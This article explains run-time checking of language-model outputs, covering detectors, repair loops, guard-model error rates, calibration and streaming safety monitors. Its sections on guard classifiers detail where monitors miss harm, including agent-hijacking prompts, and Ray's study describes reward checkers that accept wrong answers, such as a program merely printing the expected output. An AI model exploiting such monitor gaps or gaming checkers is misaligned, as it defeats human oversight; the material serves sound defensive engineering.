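# Checking AI outputs for violations and repairing them at run time

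## Checking an output and changing it

A large language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, a token being about a short word or part of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every token it knows, given the prompt and the text so far. It then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, and adds it to the text. If x stands for the prompt and y for the finished output, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the probability of the whole output is the product of the steps:

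p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

The same prompt can therefore give different outputs on different runs, some acceptable and some not. Nothing in the procedure checks the output against a rule, so if a rule matters, other software usually has to check it.

A specification is the rule or set of rules an output must satisfy, and a violation is an output, or part of one, that breaks it. A detector reads an output and returns a verdict without changing the output. A flag is a verdict that the output contains a violation. A repairer changes, replaces or regenerates an output after a flag. Engineers also call detectors validators, verifiers, monitors or guardrails, and sometimes use these names for products that include a repairer. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) defines a policy mathematically as the set of forbidden outputs, and a guard as a computable function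 that takes a prompt and an output and returns 1 (block) or 0 (pass).

### One invoice, three arrangements

Suppose a company uses a model to turn scanned invoices into database records. One invoice has three lines, for 40, 25 and 35 euros, and a total of 100. The specification requires the total in the record to equal the sum of the lines. Real invoicing systems have similar rules. Rule *IBR-CO-10* in Peppol's widely used standard for electronic invoices requires the stated sum of the line amounts to equal their actual sum, and gives a breach the severity "fatal". Suppose also that the model always copies the three lines correctly but writes the total as 100 with probability 0.7, 110 with probability 0.2 and 1000 with probability 0.1.

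The simplest arrangement is read-only checking, which reports errors without changing the output. After the model finishes the record, a short program adds up the lines and compares the sum with the stated total. If they differ, the program reports the mismatch, such as "lines sum to 100, stated total 110", and leaves the record unchanged.

In-generation editing acts earlier, while the model is still writing. The usual technique is constrained decoding. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes it as testing each possible next token against the rule and setting the probability of those that fail to zero. Once the model has written the three lines, a program could add them up and block any total other than 100.

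The third arrangement joins a detector to a repairer. When the program finds the 110, the system sends the record back to the model with the error message and a request to correct it. *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026) does this with clinical records. A fixed program checks fields, codes and ranges, and turns each error into a targeted prompt, for at most three rounds. The system logs whatever still fails as a failure, and the paper proposes human review as a fallback.

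A record that passes the check may still be wrong. The model can satisfy the sum rule by changing either the total to 100 or the 25 to 35, but only one of those records matches the paper. Ma, Lai and colleagues describe a similar case from car software in *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints*. Deleting a faulty timing event removes the violation, but it also removes the behaviour the engineer asked for, so they check each repair against the original request as well as the rules.

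### What read-only checking leaves alone

Checking is read-only when adding the detector does not change p(y|x). Over a thousand runs on the example invoice, the model will write a wrong total about 300 times with or without the detector. The detector can only affect what happens to the output afterwards. If the company holds back every flagged record, the accounts department will see only totals of 100, but the model will write 110 as often as before.

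Constrained decoding changes the distribution by giving 110 and 1000 probability zero. With repair, the first draft comes from the original distribution, but the second comes from a different one because the prompt now contains the faulty record and a message reporting the fault. Hedayati Pirouzan (2026), in *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors*, relied on the first draft being unaffected when measuring a system that generates electronic circuits. The system's checks and repairs run only after the model's first answer and cannot influence it, so he could save each circuit at successive stages and compare the saved versions without asking the model for a new circuit.

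A read-only detector can run while the model is still generating, because when a detector runs doesn't determine whether the system edits the output. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor for harmful dialogue that reads the model's internal state at every token, using only numbers the model has already computed. The monitor's verdict does not itself change any token. *C-SafeGen* (2026) also runs a detector during generation, each time the model completes a claim, but if the detector flags the claim, the system can go back and sample the passage again.

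The timing of a check limits how its verdict can be used. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) distinguish between classifying a finished response, noticing a failure under way, and warning before a failure starts. They point out that only a warning leaves time to stop or steer the generation. *Trust The Typical* (2026) recommends checking finished responses for large batches and retrospective audits, where the checks should not disturb the model's decoding.

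### Runtime verification and runtime enforcement

Software engineers distinguished between checking a program's behaviour and changing it long before language models. Runtime verification checks a program's actual behaviour against a specification, either as it runs or from a log. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, traces the research community that uses the name to a workshop in 2001, though the practice is older. In the narrow sense of the term, the monitor only receives events, analyses them and reports violations. Runtime enforcement makes the execution comply with the specification. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) describes the enforcer as a proxy wrapped around the program, which can suppress a bad action before it reaches the outside world or insert a missing one.

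Bartocci and colleagues warn that researchers disagree about what "monitoring" and "verification" mean, and some take monitoring to imply interaction with the program and verification to be passive. In *A Taxonomy for Classifying Runtime Verification Tools*, Falcone, Krstić and colleagues use "runtime verification" for the whole field, including enforcement. But their taxonomy has separate branches for whether the monitor works online (while the system runs) or offline (afterwards, say from a log file) and whether its reaction is passive or active. An active reaction requires an online monitor, because a run can't be changed after it ends.

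Whether sending an invoice back for repair counts as verification or enforcement depends on which system is being monitored. If it is the model's generation, the run is over and the violation has happened, so the detector has only done verification. The run is still going if the system is the whole pipeline that delivers records to the accounts department. A successful repair then means that no bad record gets out, which looks much more like enforcement. Cassar also has an intermediate category, runtime adaptation, in which the monitor lets the violation occur and then acts to limit the damage. A correction sent to the accounts department a day later would fit this category.

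### Counting a detector's mistakes

The detector checks the sum rule with a line of arithmetic and makes no mistakes about whether the rule holds. But the company wants a record that matches the invoice, and the sum rule gives only some evidence of whether it does.

Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, provide figures that show how good a clue it is. They had models extract data from receipts and invoices into a format of 53 fields, then tested the results against a set of rules, among them that sums agree to within 0.5%. One of their models, a version of Ministral-8B trained further on correct examples, got every field right on 74% of the receipts in a collection named CORD. Its records passed the checks 85% of the time, and 83.5% of the passing records were entirely right. Those percentages are enough to work out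 the counts per hundred receipts:

| | Record wrong | Record right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Passed | 14 | 71 | 85 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are violations, here 12 out of 15, or 80%. Recall is the share of violations that the detector flags, here 12 out of 26, or 46%. The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant outputs that the detector flags, here 3 out of 74, or about 4%. A low false-alarm rate is easy to mistake for high precision, but those 3 outputs are 20% of everything the detector flagged.

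Even among labels that an annotator had corrected by hand, 3.5% in CORD and 4.5% in a second collection failed the checks. The most common cause of these false alarms was confusion between commas and full stops in numbers. Some receipts gave a discount only as a percentage, some were cropped or faded, and on a few the shop had added up wrongly. When the shop has made a mistake, the checks reject an accurate record of the receipt and might accept an inaccurate one.

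The misses are more worrying, because there are more of them and nobody is alerted to them. Arithmetic checks cannot catch a misspelt item name. Hemmer and colleagues also skip any equation with an empty field, so a record with missing fields is checked against fewer equations.

These numbers depend on the outputs being checked as well as on the detector. On the output of Pixtral-12B, which was not trained on the task, the same validation flagged 56 of 100 records, and all 56 were wrong, a precision of 100%. Pixtral got only two receipts entirely right, so there were almost no correct records to flag by mistake. The validation missed the other 42 wrong records, a recall of 57%.

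A single figure is never enough to judge a guard. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* calls a guard "sound" if it blocks every forbidden output (a recall of 100%) and "permissive" if it passes every permitted output (a false-alarm rate of zero). A useless guard can meet either standard alone, since blocking every output makes it sound and passing every output makes it permissive.

### Why keep a detector that changes nothing

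The best reason to leave the model's output unchanged is to measure how the model behaves. The detector's flags are then evidence about the model alone, whereas repaired outputs are evidence about the model and the repairer together. In Hedayati Pirouzan's sample of 45 circuits that had already passed a format check, 17 (38%) passed the structural check before any repair and 38 (84%) passed it afterwards. Someone who saw only the finished circuits would not know that the model's own success rate was 38%. Some projects use consistency checks only for measurement. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) reports that a commercial extraction tool passed 93% of these checks and had an accuracy of 94% on individual fields.

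An unaltered measurement can still be a biased one. The checks on the CORD receipts flagged 15% of the records when 26% were wrong. But if someone has labelled a sample by hand and knows the detector's recall and false-alarm rate, the bias is correctable. Flags come from the violations caught plus the compliant outputs flagged by mistake, so if v is the true share of violations,

flag rate = recall × v + false-alarm rate × (1 − v)

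and therefore

v = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate).

The figures from the table give (0.15 − 0.04) / (0.46 − 0.04), or 0.26, as expected. For new receipts, the answer is accurate only to the extent that the detector's error rates stay the same.

A pure detector is also easy to audit, at least when its rule is explicit. Anyone with the stored record and the text of the rule can rerun the check and see whether the flag was justified. In-generation editing may leave no faulty record to examine, because the system prevented the model from writing it.

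The choice of check also depends on how much access a company has to the model. Many companies rent their models over the internet and see only the text that comes back. A monitor like *AERIC* needs the model's internal state, and constrained decoding needs control over the choice of tokens, which the customer has only if the provider offers it. A check on the finished text needs neither. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) argues for applying runtime verification to language models because engineers cannot verify a model's internal reasoning but can treat the model as an opaque component and supervise its outputs.

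A detector cannot correct a faulty answer. After it flags the invoice record, the total is still 110, and a person or a program has to deal with the record.

A detector can only select from what the model writes, so asking the model several times helps only if at least one answer is valid. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) tests a filter that draws eight outputs and returns the most probable valid one, or an invalid one if all eight are invalid. How often all eight are invalid depends on whether the model fails occasionally on every input or consistently on some. If a model has a 30% chance of writing an invalid record for any invoice, independently on each try, all eight tries fail for about one invoice in 15,000 (0.3⁸). If it instead fails every time on 30% of the invoices and never on the rest, 30% of the invoices still have no valid record after eight tries.

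An output can also pass the check and still be wrong, and generating more outputs can widen the gap between how many pass and how many are correct. Hemmer and colleagues drew sixteen records per receipt from Pixtral-12B and kept one that passed, if any did. The share of CORD receipts with a passing record rose from 44% to 83%, but the share with a passing record that was entirely correct rose only from 2% to 3%.

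## How a detector reaches its verdict

Most detectors work much like the program that checks the invoice record. They extract the part of the output that the specification covers, compare it with the specification to produce a score, and compare the score with a threshold to reach a verdict. The invoice program extracts the line amounts and the total. Its score is the gap between the stated total and the sum of the lines, and its threshold is the largest gap the company will accept, perhaps one cent.

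Extraction is easy when the output is a record with named fields, but much harder when it is prose. Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon's cloud division AWS, works on prose. A company uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the service turns it into logical rules, for example that full-time employees with more than 12 months' service can take parental leave. Suppose an employee writes that she works full time and joined 18 months ago, and a chatbot tells her she is eligible for the leave. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, several language models separately translate this exchange into values: full-time is true, months of service is 18, eligible is true. The confidence score is the share of models that agree on the translation. If it reaches the customer's threshold, a solver (a program that tests whether logical statements are consistent) compares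 the values with the rules and finds the claim valid. If too few models agree, the service reports that the text is ambiguous.

So a high score here means that the models agree on what the text says, but the answer can still be wrong. AWS calls the solver's step mathematically sound but warns that the translation can contain errors. If the variable's description doesn't mention converting years to months, "2 years" may not be translated as 24. The service also ignores anything without a variable. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The claim may pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine.

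### Format and rule checks

Programs often exchange records in JSON, a text format made up of named fields, or keys, and their values. A schema lists requirements for a record, such as which keys it must have and what type of value each key takes. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft of an internet standard, requires the verdict on a record to depend only on the schema and that record. A schema can therefore require an invoice number to have eight digits, but checking whether the supplier ever issued that invoice takes a separate lookup.

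Rule checks give the same verdict every time, but they only catch violations that someone thought to write a rule for. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) measured how much difference each rule makes in programs that check a model's answers during training and reward the ones they accept. If such a checker accepts wrong answers, the model can learn to produce them. Ray fuzzed these checkers, feeding them large numbers of deliberately faulty outputs to see which ones they accepted.

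One set of outputs consisted of tool calls, which are JSON records that a model writes to make another program do something, such as send an email. Each of ten runs used 500 wrong calls. Ray started with a checker that only looked for the required keys and added one check at a time:

| Check added | What it is meant to reject | Wrong calls still accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required keys | A call with a required field missing | 437 of 500 | 0.874 |
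| Tool name | A call to the wrong tool, such as search instead of email | 374 | 0.748 |
| Argument values | The right tool with wrong details, such as another recipient | 187 | 0.374 |
| No extra keys | Fields that do not belong in the call | 124 | 0.248 |
| No duplicate keys | The same key given twice | 62 | 0.124 |
| Exact object | A call buried in other text | 0 | 0 |

Duplicate keys are a problem because JSON Schema (2022) does not define the behaviour when a record has the same key twice. Many programs keep one value and drop the other, so the checker could approve one recipient while the email program uses another. The last step concerns extraction, where the looser checkers searched the output for anything that looked like a JSON object, while the strictest accepts an output only if all of it is a single object.

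The size of each drop depends on how many mistakes of each kind Ray put into the test, so the shares would be different for a real model's errors. None of the 500 calls were correct, so the test also cannot measure how many good calls the strictest version would reject. A checker that rejected everything would score zero too. Ray had a similar problem with an existing validator, *jsonschema*, which accepted none of 80 faulty calls, but only because it could not parse any of them.

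Ray's checkers for mathematics show how many errors can come from answer extraction alone. One checker accepted any response that contained the right number, and it let through 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring the model to mark its final answer reduced this to 28, and a stricter numerical comparison reduced it to zero.

### Program analysis, tests and simulation

If the output is a program or an engineering design, a detector can analyse its structure without running it, run it on test inputs, or simulate how it would behave. Tests cover only the cases someone chose. Ray gave two checkers the same 20 programs, 16 of them faulty. The first ran only the tests shown in the task and also accepted a program that merely printed the expected answer. It accepted all 16 faulty programs. The second used hidden tests, checked the values the programs returned, and rejected all 16. Both accepted the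 four correct programs.

Hedayati Pirouzan compared four levels of check on the same outputs. He gave GPT-4o-mini 150 requests for electronic circuits, written in Persian, English or Spanish and covering 20 categories from simple dividers to amplifiers. The model had to write each circuit as a list of components and connections, using 38 permitted component types. These are the results for the finished circuits, after the system's own attempts at repair:

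| Level | What it checks | Passed, of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The list is readable and uses only permitted types | 147 |
| Structure | The circuit has a ground, no loose ends and no shorted source | 124 |
| Simulation | The simulator ngspice accepts the circuit and runs it | 133 |
| Components | The circuit contains the parts the task specified | 111 |

Of the 33 circuits that failed the structural check or the ngspice simulation, only 10 failed both. Another 16 failed the structural check but ran in ngspice without an error or warning, and 12 of those had exactly the right parts but left one terminal unconnected. Hedayati Pirouzan demonstrated the danger with two equal resistors across a 5-volt supply. The voltage at the point between them should be 2.50 volts. If the far end of the second resistor is left unconnected, no current flows, and ngspice reports 5.00 volts without an error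 or warning.

The remaining 7 circuits passed the structural check but failed in the simulator. The structural check counts how many pins meet at each junction, so it accepts a junction between two capacitors even though no direct current can reach it. Simulators can also raise false alarms. An early version of the study's simulation test failed six oscillators because it required a steady state, which an oscillator doesn't have.

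The component check catches a different kind of error, missing or added parts. Although 133 circuits ran, only 111 had the right parts, so at least 22 ran with this error. The check only compares lists of parts, so it cannot distinguish a working amplifier from a broken one with the same parts.

Constrained decoding, which guarantees correct format, would have blocked only three of the 33 failed outputs. One was Spanish prose, and the other two specified a relay and a zener diode, which were not among the 38 types. The other 30 had faults in their connections or electrical behaviour, which a format rule cannot exclude.

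Blocking the word "relay" would not have given the user a relay either. Hedayati Pirouzan's system automatically corrects some type names, such as "rezistor" to "resistor", but he chose not to let it turn a relay into a switch, because that would discard the relay's coil and produce a circuit that simulates without errors but isn't the one the user asked for. The system reported both missing types as errors, and he counted both circuits as failures.

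When he repeated the test with a stronger model, no circuit failed the structural check but still ran. The capacitor problem remained, and one circuit failed with the same error message under both models. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes for the detector to find, but it doesn't fix the detector's own gaps.

### Comparing claims with source documents

Some rules concern facts outside the output, such as whether a cited paper exists. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) used 2,526 references to test programs and language models that check citations. Some references were real, and the others each had one of 14 kinds of error. The simplest checker tested only whether a reference's DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, led anywhere. It flagged 22% of the faulty references and 4% of the real ones. It cannot detect a genuine DOI attached to the wrong title.

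Looking up more sources does not necessarily make a detector more accurate. Without lookups, GPT-5.1 flagged 84% of faulty references and 41% of real ones. With up to five database lookups per reference, it flagged 97% of faulty references and 48% of real ones. Kim and colleagues found that the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, though real papers are routinely missing from individual databases. They recommend flagging a reference only if it is missing from all the sources or a record contradicts it, and sending other doubtful cases to a person.

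To check whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it, a detector would need the paper's full text, because even a perfect match with the databases would not show this. Conferences also have not agreed on whether a real paper cited with the wrong venue counts as a "hallucinated" citation, and Kim and colleagues found that the answer changes which checker ranks first.

### Learned classifiers and model judges

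Nobody can write an exact test for hateful or dangerous text, so a company can use a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a model judge, which is a general-purpose language model with the rule in its prompt. Many guard models are language models trained as classifiers, and they answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026) describes getting a score from such a model by reading the probability it gives to the first word of its answer. An engineer can then set a threshold for the score instead of accepting whichever word is more likely.

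These detectors can respond to meaning that no list of banned words would capture, but they make very different mistakes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models and four dedicated guards on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B missed only 8% of the harmful items but flagged 85% of the harmless ones, including someone's account of coming out to their parents. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones, including a slur-free statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Both are small, older models. The newer GPT-5.4-mini did better, flagging 10% of the harmless items and missing 19% of the harmful ones.

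The dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms on average than the general models, but some missed a lot of harm outside the policies they were built for. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four types of harm, missed half of the harmful items. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama Guard 3, a widely used guard that flagged 85% of one curated set of violations but only 54% of a set of attempts to hijack software agents with planted instructions. Its false-alarm rates were almost the same, at 9% and 10%.

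The wording of a judge's prompt also affects the verdict. When Kim and colleagues tried four versions of their prompt, the same model's false-alarm rate changed by 10 to 37 percentage points. Hu found that swapping which letter meant "flag" and which meant "do not flag" reversed the direction of a model's errors in 4 of 12 tests. An error rate measured with one prompt is therefore a poor predictor of the same model's error rate with another.

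### Location, reason and correct value

A yes or no is enough to hold back an output, but whoever repairs it needs to know what is wrong. JSON Schema (2022) defines a "flag" format for users who only want pass or fail, and three fuller formats for those who want to see the errors. A fuller report identifies the place in the record, the rule that failed and the error. The mismatch report on the invoice is one example, giving both the stated total and the sum of the lines.

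The correct value is harder to supply. The sum rule shows that the numbers disagree but not which one is wrong. A checker that compares the output with a source can supply the correct value more easily. For example, the database entry for a DOI includes the real title and authors.

AWS's service returns the rules that an invalid answer contradicts. If an answer's correctness depends on something the text leaves out, the service returns one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. Comparing the two reveals the missing condition. AWS says the service also suggests corrections for invalid content. This output gives a repairer far more information than a verdict of "unsafe" alone.

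### When violations are rare

A detector with good error rates can still be wrong most of the time it flags an output. Suppose 2% of outputs are violations, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Of 10,000 outputs, 200 are violations, and the detector flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 compliant outputs. So 180 of its 670 flags, or about 27%, are correct.

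If v is the share of violations, the general formula is

precision = recall × v / (recall × v + false-alarm rate × (1 − v)).

Overlooking v is called the base-rate fallacy. The same detector would have a precision of 61% if 8% of outputs were violations. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict misconduct, reports precision at that 8% rate because misconduct is rare in practice. None of the models it tested had both a precision of at least 70% and a miss rate of at most 25%.

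Moving the threshold changes recall and the false-alarm rate together. Raising it so that the detector flags only the highest scores removes false alarms but also lets more violations through. The middle row below is the example above, and the other two use invented but plausible error rates:

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Violations flagged, of 200 | Compliant outputs flagged, of 9,800 | Precision |
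|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 15% | 194 | 1,470 | 12% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| High | 60% | 1% | 120 | 98 | 55% |

For a given share of violations, precision depends only on the ratio of recall to the false-alarm rate. If 2% of outputs are violations, there are 49 compliant outputs for every violation, so the ratio must reach 49 for half the flags to be correct. A detector with 90% recall would then need a false-alarm rate below about 1.8%.

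Citation checking has this problem. Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic share of fabricated references at a conference. At that rate, the best of the independent checkers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has a precision of only about 16% and misses half the faulty references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finds 92% of them, but its false-alarm rate of 16% lowers its precision to about 10%. Because each flag is an accusation against a named author, they recommend that a person review every one.

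The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Hu gives the expected cost per item as

(1 − v) × false-alarm rate + v × λ × miss rate,

where λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. With λ at 1, OLMo-2-7B is the cheapest of the models Hu compares when harmful items are rare. That is weaker praise than it sounds. At v = 2%, OLMo's cost is about 0.107, while a detector that never flagged anything would cost 0.02. Running a detector on rare violations makes sense only if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, or if the detector is very precise.

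An engineer can usefully adjust the threshold only if the scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, with 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. When the false-alarm rate was limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right. Among all the verdicts to which the detector assigns a confidence of 80%, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch, also used in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), is the expected calibration error. It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

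ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. If a detector is 95% confident in 100 verdicts and gets 80 right, the gap for that bin is 0.15.

All six general-purpose models in Hu's tests were overconfident. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divides by a constant and converts the result back to a probability. The best constant for Llama-3.1-8B was 9, which lowers a confidence of 99.9% to about 68%. The method cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the model. It changed no verdicts, because each probability stays on the same side of one half, so Llama still flagged 85% of the harmless items.

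Good calibration also doesn't guarantee a good detector. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models that Hu ranked, but the highest miss rate. Sending doubtful cases to a person works best when the detector is less confident in its mistakes than in its correct verdicts. When Hu set aside the least confident half of the verdicts for human review, Gemma-2-9B's error rate on the rest fell from 17% to 8%, but OLMo's was still 25%.

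Calibration also depends on the base rate. Hu fitted the temperatures on data in which half the items were harmful. Suppose a score of 0.9 is accurate on that data, so an item with that score is nine times as likely to be harmful as harmless. If only 2% of items are harmful and nothing else changes, the odds fall from 9 to 9 × 2/98, or about 0.18, which is a probability of about 16%. A company that wants to read the scores as probabilities therefore has to recalibrate them on a labelled sample of its own outputs.

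## Reading along while the model writes

Chatbots usually stream their answers, displaying the text as the model writes it. A detector that waits for the whole answer may flag it after the user has read the harmful part. Some detectors therefore check the unfinished text. Each check covers the prefix, everything the model has written so far, usually together with the user's prompt. This is still read-only checking as long as nothing acts on the flag while the model is writing.

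### After the response, the sentence or the token

| Time of check | Context the detector has | What the user may already have read | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the whole response | All of the text | Everything, unless the system holds the text back | One check, plus the full writing time if the system holds the text back |
| After each sentence | All complete sentences so far | Earlier sentences, and the latest one if there is no buffer | With a buffer, about one sentence and one check |
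| After each token | Everything up to the current token, often mid-phrase | Everything up to about the current token | Under a millisecond per token for some detectors |

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the delay from sentence checks by replaying test responses at different writing speeds. The average response had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. If the model pauses for a verdict after every chunk, the checks add 576 milliseconds. If it keeps writing during the checks, they add 36 milliseconds at most of the speeds tested, the same as a single check at the end.

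Those figures leave out the time a user waits for the first words. A model that writes 40 tokens a second takes four seconds to write a 160-token response. The user waits all four seconds if the system holds back the whole response, but only about 0.3 seconds if it holds back one chunk of ten tokens.

### A one-sentence buffer

SentGuard, the system that Yu and colleagues built, keeps writing, checking and display one sentence apart:

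1. The model writes sentence 1 into a hidden buffer, and a punctuation mark shows where the sentence ends.
2. While the model writes sentence 2, the guard checks the prompt and sentence 1.
3. If the guard's probability of "unsafe" is below the threshold, the user sees sentence 1. The guard then checks sentences 1 and 2 together while the model writes sentence 3.
4. The system repeats this until the response ends or the guard flags a prefix. After a flag, the user doesn't see the latest sentence and the system can stop the model.

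The checks keep up with the model only if each one takes less time than writing a chunk. At 160 tokens a second, the model writes a ten-token chunk in 62.5 milliseconds, and the check takes 36 milliseconds. At 320 tokens a second, the check takes longer than writing the chunk, and the total added delay rises to about 103 milliseconds.

Yu and colleagues trained the guard, a small language model, on complete conversations and then on conversations cut off partway through the response, with extra cuts near the first harmful sentence. On the WildGuardTest test set, adding the cut-off conversations raised the share of unsafe responses that the guard flagged within two sentences from 61% to 89%.

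Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged an average of 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences, and it flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point. The sets were BeaverTails, Safe-RLHF, XSTest, WildGuardTest and StreamSafe, which Yu and colleagues made themselves. They compared SentGuard with five other guard models and two general-purpose models. These are simple averages of the results on the five sets:

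| Detector | Unsafe responses flagged within two sentences | Safe responses flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| WildGuard-7B | 80.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 73.7% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.3% | 17.8% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 58.1% | 11.5% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 53.6% | 9.0% |

SentGuard has an advantage on StreamSafe because its training data came from the same collection. Without StreamSafe, its lead over WildGuard-7B shrinks from about ten percentage points to six. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF. The two-sentence measure counts from the start of the response, not from the start of the harm, so a guard that flags an unsafe response before anything harmful has appeared still scores a success.

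### Checking every token

Having a guard model write out a verdict after every token would be slow and take a lot of computation. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a method that takes less. A guard model, like any language model, computes a list of numbers called activations for each token it reads. A small added layer, called a head, converts these numbers into a probability that the text is unsafe. The activations at each token depend only on the text up to that point, so a single pass through the response gives a verdict on every prefix.

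The guard can be a separate model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one, Qwen3Guard-Stream, that receives the user's prompt and then each new token as the main model writes it. One head judges the prompt, and another judges the response, labelling each token safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. Qwen3Guard-Stream needs no access to the main model's activations, but it requires running two models. In *PGuard*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that serving a large guard model alongside the main model could raise the total cost to 2.7 times that of the main model alone.

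A detector can avoid most of this overhead by reading the activations of the model that is writing the response. In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) attached a small network of 20 million parameters to a model they left unchanged. The network updates a running memory at every token, so its score reflects how the risk has developed over the response. Each training response had only one label, harmful or harmless. They trained the score to be low for the first ten tokens and to match the label for the last ten, and penalised it for fluctuating or falling between those two stretches. This assumes that harm never begins in the first few words, which isn't always true.

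Li and colleagues tested Kelp on responses that the protected models had written themselves, because a detector that works on another model's text may do worse on these. They report F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

When a single flagged token was enough to flag the response, Kelp's F1 was 0.83 on prompts from the WildGuard collection and 0.92 on prompts from the S-Eval collection. Kelp added about 0.42 milliseconds per token, so a 1,024-token response took 23.1 seconds instead of 22.7.

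PGuard also reads the protected model's activations, from three layers. Lin and colleagues trained it on responses labeled passage by passage, which costs less than labeling every token. PGuard outputs its scores alongside the text and does not affect how the model chooses tokens. In their speed tests, it slowed the model's output by less than 3%. Its best version had an average F1 of 0.86 on eight sets of responses, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 0.88 for YuFeng-XGuard, a guard that writes out its reasoning.

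Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, tried to avoid token labels altogether. They started with a guard model that judges finished text, on the theory that its activations already contain signs of risk at each token. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features of which only a few are active at once, makes these signs easier to find. Fang and colleagues scored each feature by how well it separates unsafe examples from safe ones:

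s = (mean on unsafe − mean on safe) / (standard deviation on unsafe + standard deviation on safe).

They typically keep the 32 features with the highest scores. The risk score at each token is the sum of these features' activations, each multiplied by its s.

NExT-Guard had an average F1 of 0.84 on three sets of responses, compared with 0.77 for the best other streaming detector. When Lin and colleagues tested the method on eight sets, its average F1 was only 0.63, and it flagged 44% of harmless responses in two tests of excessive blocking. They had applied it to Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, instead of a guard model, and had to choose the thresholds themselves. On the three sets that both teams used, Lin and colleagues' scores were only 5 to 9 points lower than Fang and colleagues'. Most of the drop came from sets that Fang and colleagues had not tried.

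An early flag can be a sign of a bad detector. Fang and colleagues had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses. Two detectors trained on token labels, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B, tended to flag responses before that token, probably because they reacted to individual keywords. Lin and colleagues report that PGuard flagged 86.3% of the unsafe responses it detected within the first tenth of the text. That figure leaves out the unsafe responses PGuard missed and doesn't show how many flags came before the harm.

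### How repeated checks add up

A false-alarm rate that looks negligible for one check can be serious for a whole response. Suppose, purely as arithmetic, that a detector wrongly flags a harmless prefix 0.1% of the time and that its checks are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless response of 20 sentences, checked once per sentence, has about a 2% chance of triggering at least one. For a harmless response of 500 tokens, checked once per token, the chance is about 39%. To keep it below 1% over 500 checks, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.002% per check.

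In practice the checks are correlated. The prefix at token 301 is the prefix at token 300 plus one token, so the detector usually gives both the same verdict. If the verdict were always the same within each block of 25 tokens, 500 checks would amount to 20 independent ones, and the chance of a false alarm would fall from 39% to about 2%.

Lin and colleagues measured how long PGuard's high scores last. Among responses flagged by the versions that average over earlier tokens, more than 95% had scores above 0.5 for at least 20 tokens in a row, and about 93% had them for at least 50. For versions that judge each token without a memory, only 60% to 69% of flagged responses had a run of 50. The flagged responses included real violations, so the figures don't measure how much this persistence reduces false alarms.

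Some detectors do much worse when they check every token, even if those checks are correlated. Li and colleagues tested a version of Kelp without the training that keeps its scores steady. Its F1 on WildGuard was 0.84 when only its final verdict counted, but 0.51 when any flagged token was enough to flag the response. The full version scored 0.85 and 0.83 under the same two rules. An engineer therefore needs the false-alarm rate per response, measured with the same number of checks as in the deployed system.

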